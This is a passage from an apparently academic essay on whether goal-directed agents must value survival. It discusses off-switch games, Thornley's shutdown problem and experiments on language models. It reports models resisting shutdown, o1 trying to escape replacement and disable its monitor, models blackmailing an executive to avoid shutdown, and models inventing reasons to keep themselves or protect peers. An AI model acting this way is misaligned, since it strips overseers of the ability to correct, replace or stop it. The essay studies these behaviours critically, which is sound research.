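A better reply is that an agent must value its survival only until it has achieved its purpose. This fits the probe, which protects itself for seven years. It also fits the robot that has delivered its coffee, because Gewirth's argument covers beings that act or intend to act, and a robot with no errands left does neither. But the reply gives up most of the original claim. The probe now has reason to survive only because it has measurements to make, and only until it has made them. This leaves the single-goal claim and Beyleveld's charge that an agent who ignored such a reason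 would be incoherent.

The librarian is harder for the defender to explain because it steps aside before its task is finished. By hypothesis, it wants only a finished catalogue. Some agents do want to do such work themselves, and being replaced would defeat their purpose, but the defender would have to change the example to say this of the librarian. As for the translator, the defender could say that the agent is the whole group of two hundred copies, so stopping one does not end the agent. This may be the right way to count copies, though it implies that a running program can have purposes and plans without being an agent that must value its own survival.

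### A robot that is unsure what its owner wants

All four agents accept their end because they can see that their task doesn't need them. Owners usually also want to be able to switch a machine off even when it had been planning to carry on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical version of a proposal that Russell, a co-author, made in Scientific American. He proposed that the robot should try to do what its owner wants while being unsure what that is.

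The game has two players, a robot and its owner. The robot moves first and can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the owner either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff, which is the action's value to the owner, or 0 if the robot ends up off. Only the owner knows this value.

Suppose the robot is thinking of reorganising the kitchen. It believes there is a 0.6 probability that its owner will be pleased, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that she will hate the result, which is worth −20. Its options are worth:

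- acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the owner: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to its owner is the robot's best option because she will stop it in exactly the cases where she would hate the result. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working but no reason to press it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the owner is rational, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring beats the next best option by the smaller of what the robot expects to gain in the good cases (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the harm it expects to avoid in the bad ones (0.4 × 20 = 8).

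The advantage of asking disappears if the robot is certain. A robot that knows the new kitchen is worth +10 gets 10 whether it acts or first asks a perfectly rational owner. If there is any chance that she will wrongly say no, it does better not to ask. The ordinary coffee robot is in this position because it has no doubt about its goal, so it has nothing to learn from somebody reaching for the switch.

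The owner's choice also has to depend on what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a lightning strike, from which the robot learns nothing about its plans.

Real owners are somewhere between perfectly rational and random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider one who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and lets an action of value U go ahead with probability

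1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the owner allows a good kitchen 73% of the time and a bad one 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 3.4, which is less than 6 but still better than the alternatives. At the other extreme is a toddler alone in a self-driving car on the way to preschool. The car knows where it should go and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

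The kitchen robot pursues a goal. It weighs its options, and it will reorganise the kitchen well if its owner agrees. It values running only when running serves her, so when she presses the switch, it learns that q is higher than p. The design is therefore a counterexample to Hinton's "any", at least when the owner is rational. A devoted nurse whose whole aim is her patient's comfort has a purpose of her own, even though the patient decides what comfort is, so requiring that an agent's purposes be its own need not exclude the robot.

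### When the robot has reason not to ask

The main objection in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) is that the robot may doubt the answer it gets. In an example taken from Russell, Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answers are always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she would approve the booking 90% of the time and it would then be worth 45 on average. Rob is already so confident that the booking is good for her that asking adds only 0.5.

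Now let ε be the probability that Alice's answer is misleading, because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is below 40 as soon as ε exceeds about 1.2%. Rob does better to book without asking.

The kitchen robot is much less sensitive to its owner's mistakes. If the owner's answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth 6 − 14ε, which stays above 0 until ε reaches about 43%. Beyond that, the robot would switch itself off, because it expects the new kitchen to do more harm than good. So the risk of a wrong answer leads the robot to defy its owner only when it is confident that its plan is good, which is a problem because owners most need the switch when a machine is confident and wrong.

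Neth points out that when Rob defers to Alice, it gets information but also gives up the option of booking after she says no. So the principle that free information can't make a rational agent's decisions worse on average doesn't imply that Rob should ask her. If Rob kept that option and ε were 2%, it would listen to her and then book the hotel whatever she said.

Some agents might not even want the information. An agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case, works with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, or isn't certain it will draw the right conclusion from what it learns. Neth expects advanced machines to lack that certainty, because updating probabilities exactly takes too much computation and physical systems can go wrong.

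The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't need to specify exactly what people want. Neth's most damaging point is that if answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about people's wishes, which are presumably just as hard to specify. Neth accepts that machines might still defer most of the time, but replies that one failure could be irreversible and that people mislead each other about their wishes all the time.

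*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops another assumption, that the owner knows everything the robot knows. A robot that has found a leak behind the kitchen cupboards may expect its owner to refuse only because she doesn't know about the leak. In such games, giving either side more information can make the robot either more or less likely to defer, so telling owners more doesn't always help.

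These objections weaken the off-switch game as a safety guarantee, but they don't support the structural claim. Rob ignores Alice because it is confident that she will like the hotel, and it assigns no value to its own survival.

### Why a preference about the button leads to interference

A designer who can't rely on a machine's beliefs might want the machine to leave its off switch alone whatever it believes. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that the agent would let people switch it off and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

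In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley explains why it is difficult to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero doesn't pose this problem, because it doesn't know that anybody could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. The difficulty arises with agents that know about the button and can influence whether somebody presses it.

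Thornley considers a case where the agent can affect only the probability that somebody presses the button. Suppose that probability is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the pressing, and 90% if it tries to cause it. If the agent prefers what will happen when nobody presses the button, it will try to prevent the pressing, because that gives it a 90% chance of the outcome it prefers, compared with 50% if it leaves the button alone and 10% if it tries to cause the pressing. If it prefers what will happen when somebody presses the button, it will try to cause the pressing for the same reason.

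The central assumption is that an agent prefers a better chance of the better outcome. Thornley needs five others. The agent's preferences must be transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and its preference between two options must not depend on what else is available. It must look at least one step ahead. It must be indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes it considers equally good, and it must not care about tampering with the button except for the effects.

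The theorem shows how any preference about the button leads to behaviour, whether or not the agent prefers to survive. An agent that prefers shutdown interferes with the button just as readily as one that wants to avoid it. An agent that switches itself off in the middle of every errand also fails to serve its owner's purposes.

Thornley proves that useful agents will usually have a preference about the button, which undermines the obvious solution of building an agent without one. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer when the length of its life is the same. If it considers a short life with three facts exactly as good as a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that same long life. Each short life can therefore be exactly as good as at most one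 long life. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, at most six can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

Designers also can't rely on what the agent must give up to tamper with the button to deter it. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up 50 facts today in order to discover 101 tomorrow. Under Thornley's assumptions, it will then also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent is more useful in this respect, but it will also give up more to prevent a shutdown, so c has to be larger to deter it from tampering.

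### Being asked to stop

Thorstad thinks Thornley's argument leaves out what happens when people ask the agent to shut down. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers to eat it, but when Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. The theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it for anything, but safety depends on its preferences afterwards.

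A request to stop changes what the agent believes. Suppose that delivering coffee is worth 1 to a robot, flooding the kitchen is worth −20 and being off is worth 0. At first the robot puts the chance of a flood at 1%, so carrying on is worth 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79. Then its owner shouts at it to stop. If the robot now puts the chance of a flood at 20%, carrying on is worth 0.80 − 4.00 = −3.20, so it prefers to be off.

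Thornley's theorem still applies after the robot has changed its mind, and it now implies that the robot will try to bring about its own shutdown. Thorstad sees nothing generally wrong with that when a machine is about to cause a catastrophe. But his reply depends on the robot treating a request as good evidence, and Neth's example of Rob shows that a confident machine might not.

Thorstad also argues that an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it has tampered with the button after being asked not to, which would violate one of Thornley's assumptions. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering, but he doubts anyone could be sure the dislike was general enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy, or get another agent to interfere. The dislike might also be too weak to stop an agent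 that finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

Thorstad answers that designers need to train this particular dislike only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop, which Thornley hasn't shown. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but isn't going to eat him. Thorstad wants machines to stop before a catastrophe, and ordinary concern for people may be enough for that. But Thornley wants assurance that an agent will never interfere with the button, which a general tendency to behave decently can't provide.

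### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own remedy is to drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. A person may have no preference between a job in Lisbon and one in Oslo, and still have none if the Oslo job pays fifty euros more. If the person had considered the two jobs equally good, the extra fifty euros would have made the person prefer Oslo. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

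Thornley wants agents to have no preference between any two lives of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four when both lives are short, or when both are long, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 comparisons between a short life and a long one. It would then have no reason to cause or prevent the pressing of the button. In an online discussion of *The Shutdown Problem*, he explains that the agent needn't keep the probability of shutdown constant in every situation. It should lack a preference only among actions that affect nothing except that probability.

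An agent without a preference might still tamper with the button arbitrarily. As Thorstad reports, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues therefore trained agents to choose at random between shorter and longer lives. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could extend the game by stepping on a button. Cullen and colleagues measured how evenly the agents chose among the possible game lengths, and what share of the coins they could have collected at each length they did collect. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

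Thorstad objects that such agents perform badly in a more ordinary sense. In his example, the grid has two coins, and the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Five steps are enough to collect both coins. Suppose two steps are enough for only one. An agent that simply wants coins always presses the button and gets two, while an agent that is neutral about the game's length presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offered a hundred coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time and average 50.5 coins instead of 100.

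Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which says that you shouldn't pay because you will be richer if you haven't, whether or not you go to prison. That argument leaves out that paying makes prison less likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that pressing the button gives it more time. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one.

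How much this matters depends on how often the machine needs to extend its own running time. With two possible running times, the agent still gets the better one half the time, so it can't lose much more than half the coins. With ten, it might lose about nine-tenths. If an empty battery counted as the end of a life, a neutral robot would have no preference between plugging itself in and letting the battery run down, so its owner would have to plug it in. That might be acceptable for a machine that could do serious damage, but it is a major drawback for a coffee robot.

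The neutral agent does seem to pursue a goal. It finds efficient routes to the coins, and an observer could predict its moves from its interest in them. It can't rank all its options, as Omohundro's chess robot can, but Gewirth never required this of an agent, and the requirement would exclude most people. Thorstad's objection suggests a better argument against counting it as an agent, that anything that really wanted coins would want the time to collect more of them. But the agent's goal may be to do well in whatever time it has. Regan's Zeke, who wants to worship Baal only for as long as he happens to live, has the same kind of goal.

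*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's remedy with the off-switch game. The human sends the machine a message with her preferences among its actions and an instruction about shutdown. The machine can try to block or cause its own shutdown. Its preferences about shutdown and about everything else must be independent of each other. The "non-Archimedean" utilities in the title allow one value to outweigh any amount of another, so no amount of coffee or medicine could justify ignoring the instruction.

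### Agents that want to be off

A more direct approach is to make shutdown the goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that Martin and colleagues designed in 2016. It receives a negative reward in every state except a permanent "death" state, where the reward is zero, so each step before death lowers its total. If each step gives −1 and the switch is three steps away, going straight there totals −3, while going by way of the café, which takes eight steps, totals −8. The agent is fairly safe but of little use, because it shuts itself down instead of working.

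In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson nevertheless propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers could get work out of such a machine by keeping the switch out of its reach and pressing it only when the work was done. A machine asked to make coffee, for example, would make it in order to be turned off. They think that developers could train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and that the agents would avoid some of the dangerous subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. The goal would also act as a tripwire, because a machine that became able to reach its own switch would presumably use it, and so reveal the ability before it could do much harm.

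Soares and colleagues had objected that an agent like this would manipulate people into shutting it down. If making coffee would get the machine shut down in ten minutes and starting a small fire would do so in one, it has a reason to start the fire. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem, but developers would at least have to make sure that doing the work was the machine's easiest way to get shut down. The exact goal also matters, because a machine with the goal of staying off permanently would have a reason to make sure that nobody could restart it, and might cause extensive damage beyond itself in the process.

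A shutdown-seeking machine fails by Thornley's standard because it tries to get its shutdown button pressed. It is still a very useful test of the claim that self-preservation follows from having goals at all, because it has a goal, makes plans and works for people as a means to being shut down. It has a reason to keep running until the coffee is ready, since otherwise it may not earn its shutdown, but it has that reason only because shutdown is its goal.

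Ayn Rand tied goals to life, so she would have denied that a shutdown-seeking machine has any. Di Paolo would presumably say that it lacks the kind of body that caring requires. Both objections also apply to Russell's coffee robot, so neither view can explain why that robot would resist being switched off.

### Agents indifferent to their own existence

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, wants machines that neither seek nor avoid their end. Mao sees self-preservation as the root of deception and resistance to shutdown in AI, and argues that a safe superintelligence must be indifferent to its own continuation by design. To define this, take two states of the world, s and s′, that differ only in whether the agent is running. Let U be the agent's utility, and let G measure how far it has achieved its final goal. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

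U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′).

Running therefore matters to the agent only as far as it makes a difference to the goal.

Mao describes an AI that has spent five years working to preserve and expand human knowledge. If a more capable successor becomes available, the AI supports being replaced and is open about its limitations. It behaves like the robot librarian, and for the same reason.

But the definition also fits Russell's coffee robot, which disables its off switch only because being off would mean less coffee. The definition rules out valuing survival for its own sake, but Omohundro and Bostrom never assumed that agents do this. Mao recognises that an indifferent agent might resist an unjustified shutdown for the sake of its goal. Mao is therefore wrong to say that such a system "has no competing interests with its operators by definition", because it will compete with them whenever they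 want something other than its goal.

To deal with this, Mao adds a "truncated self-reference constraint", which removes "I continue to exist" from what the agent can reason about when it plans. A coffee robot with this constraint could consider whether the kettle was full but not whether it would still be running when the water boiled. Mao admits that a capable agent could get round the constraint by reasoning about "task continuity" or "resource availability" instead, and that nobody has shown the constraint would last if the agent modified itself. A robot under a stricter rule, which forbade it to consider anything that depends on its running, would struggle to plan to charge its battery or to warn its owner that it would be unavailable on Thursday.

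The agent also can't be responsible for maintaining its own indifference. If it valued being indifferent, it would again have something to protect, and so a reason to resist anyone who tried to change that. Mao argues that developers should instead build the indifference in from the start and monitor it from outside. They could do this partly by training the system in separate episodes, so that it never gets a reward for still existing in the next one.

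Mao also scored 600 texts by six AI models for features such as how often they refer to a future self. These scores measure how a model writes about its end, not whether it would resist it. Mao warns that a system might have learned to write calmly about being replaced while still preferring to continue.

Without the added constraint, Mao's agent doesn't challenge the position of Gewirth's defenders, because it values survival as a means to its goal, which is all that Beyleveld requires. With the constraint, the agent may have a purpose that requires its survival and still give survival no weight. This brings it closer than any of the other designs to the agent that Beyleveld would call incoherent. But Beyleveld's charge applies to an agent that recognizes what its purpose requires. Mao's agent can't recognize this, so its failure to value survival is a gap in its planning rather than a contradiction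 in its values.

A defender could reply that something unable to think about its own existence doesn't understand what it is to be an agent, and so isn't one. That is a reasonable definition of agency for Gewirth's purposes, since he was asking what people must accept when they reflect on what they are doing. But it also excludes MuZero, which plans many moves ahead but doesn't represent the possibility of being turned off.

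## Shutdown and replacement experiments with language models

For a long time, nobody could test these arguments on a system that could read about its own shutdown and act on that information. Language models with access to files and email can do both, and Chin calls them the first widely available systems powerful enough for a detailed test. Companies first train a model to predict text, most of which people wrote, and then train it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests. Unlike the chess robot, the model has no single goal that anyone can look up, so if it resists being switched off, there are several possible reasons.

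If a model values survival only as a means to completing its task, it should stop resisting shutdown once the task is finished or a better successor is ready. A model that valued survival for its own sake would still have a reason to resist in both cases. If models resist because they are imitating human writing, their resistance should vary with details that matter to a story but make no difference to the task.

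| Change to the experiment | Survival is a means to the task | The model values survival for its own sake | The model imitates human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has already finished its task | No resistance | Resistance | Depends on how such stories usually go |
| A better successor will take over | No resistance, if the model trusts the successor | Resistance | Possible resistance, since people often defend their jobs |
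| The operator ranks shutdown above the task | Little or no resistance | Resistance, unless the model cares more about obeying | Depends on the character it is playing |
| The AI in the scenario gets a different name | No change | No change | Possible change |

These experiments cannot test the structural claim, because it concerns what an agent is committed to, not what it will do. A model could contradict itself by shutting down without protest, or resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to consistency.

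### Interrupting a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), of the independent laboratory Palisade Research, ran what Thorstad regards as the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

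When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the message added that the models should shut down even if this interfered with their current task. It fell to 2% when the message gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

Chin, describing the same research, reports that Grok 4 still resisted about 90% of the time under the strong wording. The two figures can't describe the same condition. Palisade varied the instruction's placement as well as its wording, putting it either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), and this may explain the difference. If so, moving the instruction changed resistance from almost none to almost constant.

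Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, looked for the cause by building a similar test at Google DeepMind. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some versions 500 times with each of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They counted a model as compliant only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down, so a model that saved its work first failed. This strict measure helps explain why Gemini looks so much worse here than in Palisade's study, where it nearly always complied.

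| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied | o3 and o4-mini complied |
|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% | – |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% | – |
| Clear instruction that shutdown comes before the maths, and how to comply | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% | 100% |

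In the last version, the models were in the same position as a coffee robot that has delivered its coffee, and they stopped every time. The instrumental account predicts this result, which is also evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake. A model might still have a weak desire to survive but care more about following instructions. Even zero failures to stop in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

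Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue that the model resisted shutdown because its instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked it to do the maths and to allow shutdown, without saying which mattered more. That explains why clearer wording reduced the resistance, but a model that couldn't tell which instruction took priority might just as easily have shut down. The unfinished maths gave it a reason to carry on. So the ambiguity and the single-goal claim seem to be parts of one explanation, in which the task makes staying on useful and the unclear instructions leave the model free to stay on.

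Commenters on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post debated what the experiment shows about AI in general. One of the authors distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, where a model protects itself to finish its current task, from a general tendency to protect itself in any situation. A critic replied that the narrow kind is enough to produce the general tendency, because a model could work out in every session that survival is useful. The author thought the main question was whether operators can choose a model's goals each time they use it. If they can, they can tell it that allowing shutdown always comes first. The experiment can't resolve this disagreement, because every run used the same sort of task and the convergence claim covers many sorts.

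The models may also not have believed that anything was at stake. Gemini's written reasoning often treated the shutdown message as a puzzle. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, the reasoning questioned whether the message was part of the real challenge. With an advance instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini failed to comply in fewer runs, but the reasoning raised this question in 89% of them. One comment compared Gemini's situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the next key will end the game. Most players would assume that they were supposed to get the key without ending the game.

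One of Palisade's results is harder to explain as an effort to finish the task. According to Chin, models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again, although an ordinary shutdown would also have interrupted the maths. A model that expected to resume after an ordinary shutdown would have an instrumental reason to resist a permanent one more. But a model that had learned from stories how characters behave when they face death might act the same way.

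### Threats of replacement

Replacement is in some ways a better test than interruption, because the new model may finish the work. In 2024, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 model a strongly worded goal and let it discover from messages that a new model would soon replace it. Chin reports that o1 tried to escape replacement in about 2% of tests. It also tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests, but in under 1% without the strong wording. This fits the instrumental account, which predicts that resistance varies with the importance of the goal. However, Apollo was testing whether o1 could find such strategies, not how often it would use them in ordinary work.

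In a larger study for Anthropic, *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave sixteen models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time.

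Lynch and colleagues varied whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's plans. The law firm DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) explains that either condition could be enough to provoke harmful behaviour, and that models behaved ethically when neither was present. So a model might act harmfully to protect its goal when nobody was threatening to replace it, or when it faced replacement but no goal conflict.

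The case where replacement was the only threat is the most relevant to self-preservation. Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal, only emails describing a new system that had exactly the same priorities and performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. A model that believed the emails and valued survival only as a means should have accepted the change, like the robot librarian with a better successor.

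But in a passage quoted in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, Lynch and colleagues say that some models doubted the claim that the new system had the same priorities, or distrusted the executive because of the affair. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. A few simply wrote that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that permitted it. Lynch and colleagues suspect a combination of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. The first two kinds of response could be instrumental, even if mistaken. The last kind looks more like valuing survival itself, but a model can also write such a sentence because it suits the scene.

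Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that their scenario was artificial, that they had deliberately removed less harmful options, and that they had seen nothing similar in real use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". That is a reasonable purpose, but a scenario chosen for its impact can't show how often models would blackmail people in real use. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. Claude was much more likely to blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning, so at least in this scenario, the belief that it was a game doesn't fully explain the models' misbehaviour.

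The wording of the system prompt also had a large effect. *From 8B to frontier* extends the blackmail test to 22 models and about 7,000 responses. In an earlier experiment it describes, a few sentences of permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small model, from 18% to 68%. Bostrom expects more capable agents to be better at seeing that survival is useful, but with these instructions the small model's rate was comparable to those of the most advanced models.

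### Choosing between oneself and a better successor

In the blackmail scenario, a model could resist replacement because it distrusted the executive or his plans. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, April 2026) removes most of this conflict by asking for a recommendation about a software upgrade. The researchers gave a model the same decision twice, telling it once that it was the system already in use and once that it was the candidate to replace that system. Both versions included the same test scores, and the candidate's average was up to five percentage points higher.

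They don't assume that an upgrade is always right, since switching systems has costs. Suppose the current system scores 80 and the candidate 82. If switching is as bad as losing three points, the company should keep the current system, and if it is as bad as losing one, the company should switch. But the answer shouldn't depend on which of the two is giving the advice. Migliarini and colleagues therefore count only the cases where the model changes sides in its own favour:

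self-preservation rate = scenarios where it says "keep me" in one role and "install me" in the other ÷ all scenarios.

The rate would be 0% for a model that always judged by the scores and 25% for one that tossed a coin each time. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. The table compares some of their rates with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

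| Model | GPQA Diamond score | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 85.7% | 77.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 35.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.3% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.6% | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 3.5% |

When the biased models played the current system, they often invented reasons to keep it, such as the cost of integrating a new one. They dismissed the same costs when they played the candidate. In one example, a model acknowledged in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests, then planned to mention stability and integration costs, though neither was in the prompt. The bias was greatest when the candidate's lead was under two percentage points, and decreased as the lead grew.

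Migliarini and colleagues present this as evidence about instrumental convergence, but on the instrumental account, a system that cared only about the company's work would have no reason to stay when the candidate would do that work better. If the candidate were only slightly better, the gain might not justify the disruption of switching, but that can't explain why the model's choice changes when its role does. The result therefore suggests that the model has a preference for itself that doesn't come from the task.

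It is less clear that this is a preference for survival. The model learns its role from a sentence in the prompt, and nobody is actually going to replace it. A model that argued for whichever side it was assigned would have a rate of 100%. It would also recommend itself when assigned the role of candidate, even though the candidate isn't yet running and has no operation to preserve.

Migliarini and colleagues partly answer this by asking each model to judge the same scenarios as an outsider. Qwen3-30B-Instruct agreed with its own neutral verdict about 87% of the time when it played the candidate, but only about 32% of the time when it played the current system. So most of its inconsistency came from resisting replacement, not from promoting itself as a candidate. Other models with high rates showed a similar difference, though it was much smaller in Gemma-3-12B. The difference is evidence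 against the idea that these models argue equally hard for any side, but it doesn't show whether they wish to survive or are convincingly playing somebody whose job is at risk.

How the prompt described the successor also affected the result. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate was 76.6% in the standard test, 81.4% when the prompt mentioned a competitor and 67.9% when it called the new model a fine-tuned version of the old one. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that models resist a break in their identity. An instrumental explanation is also possible, because a fine-tuned version is more likely to share the old model's goals. Telling the model directly to accept replacement reduced the rate to 32.1%, and the remaining cases are hard to explain by ambiguous instructions alone.

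Letting models reason more usually reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. For Qwen3-8B, it was 85.6% without reasoning and 41.6% with it. The drop is easier to explain if the bias is a first reaction that reasoning can correct. Better reasoning should have preserved the bias if it came from a correct calculation that survival was useful.

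Models that reason more may show less bias only because they notice that they are being tested. Migliarini and colleagues checked this in two models by altering their internal activity to suppress signs of this awareness. Bias stayed about the same in one model and fell in the other, whereas it should have risen if the models had been hiding it. The researchers couldn't try this with the Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned conflicts of interest or its own bias in 42.6% of its answers, so its low rate of bias could reflect either good judgement or an awareness of what the test was about.

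A low rate doesn't guarantee a sensible decision either. When Migliarini and colleagues used the names and published scores of real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger results. Favoring a company's products is different from self-preservation, and the task doesn't call for either.

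In another version, the current system was a known security risk. The bias persisted, with rates between about 31% and 78%. It was lower than in the standard test for three of the six models and higher for the other three. If the bias were instrumental and the models cared about the company's interests, it should have fallen clearly in all six.

### Learning from stories

People who are about to lose their jobs often find reasons why they should stay, and fictional AIs often fight whoever tries to switch them off. A model trained on many accounts of both might reproduce the behaviour without having anything to gain. Anthropic now believes the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

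In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's later training was accidentally rewarding such behaviour, and concluded that it mostly failed to cover the situation. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when the model acted alone in a company's email system, it fell back on what it had learned from pretraining. The researchers think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

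In a test scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably less often when the AI in the prompt was called Claude than when it had another name, with nothing else changed. A name doesn't affect whether sabotage would help with the task, so the instrumental account can't explain the difference. The difference would make sense if the model has learned to behave well as the character Claude and plays other AIs more like the AIs in fiction.

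In another test, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, and misbehaviour fell even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a larger version that combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that training texts can change how a model responds to the threat of shutdown. It doesn't prove that earlier training texts caused the original behaviour. Thorstad's point that other goals can compete with survival would explain the fall equally well, since the new texts may have given the model values that outweighed an instrumental reason to survive.

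In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), models trained on arguments for their own continued operation also made such arguments in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. They cited the knowledge, working relationships and unfinished work that would be lost. These are instrumental reasons, but the models had learned them from examples, so a model that gives a good instrumental argument for staying on may not have worked it out from its goal.

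Some models protect other models as well as themselves. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that all the models they evaluated, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes misbehaved to protect another model from shutdown, though nobody had given them that goal. The effect was stronger when the two models had worked well together. Protecting the other model might be instrumental if it could help with the task. The replication in *Peer preservation in LLMs* found no significant difference between protecting an AI from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired. That looks more like loyalty to a colleague, a common theme in human writing, than concern for the survival of machines.

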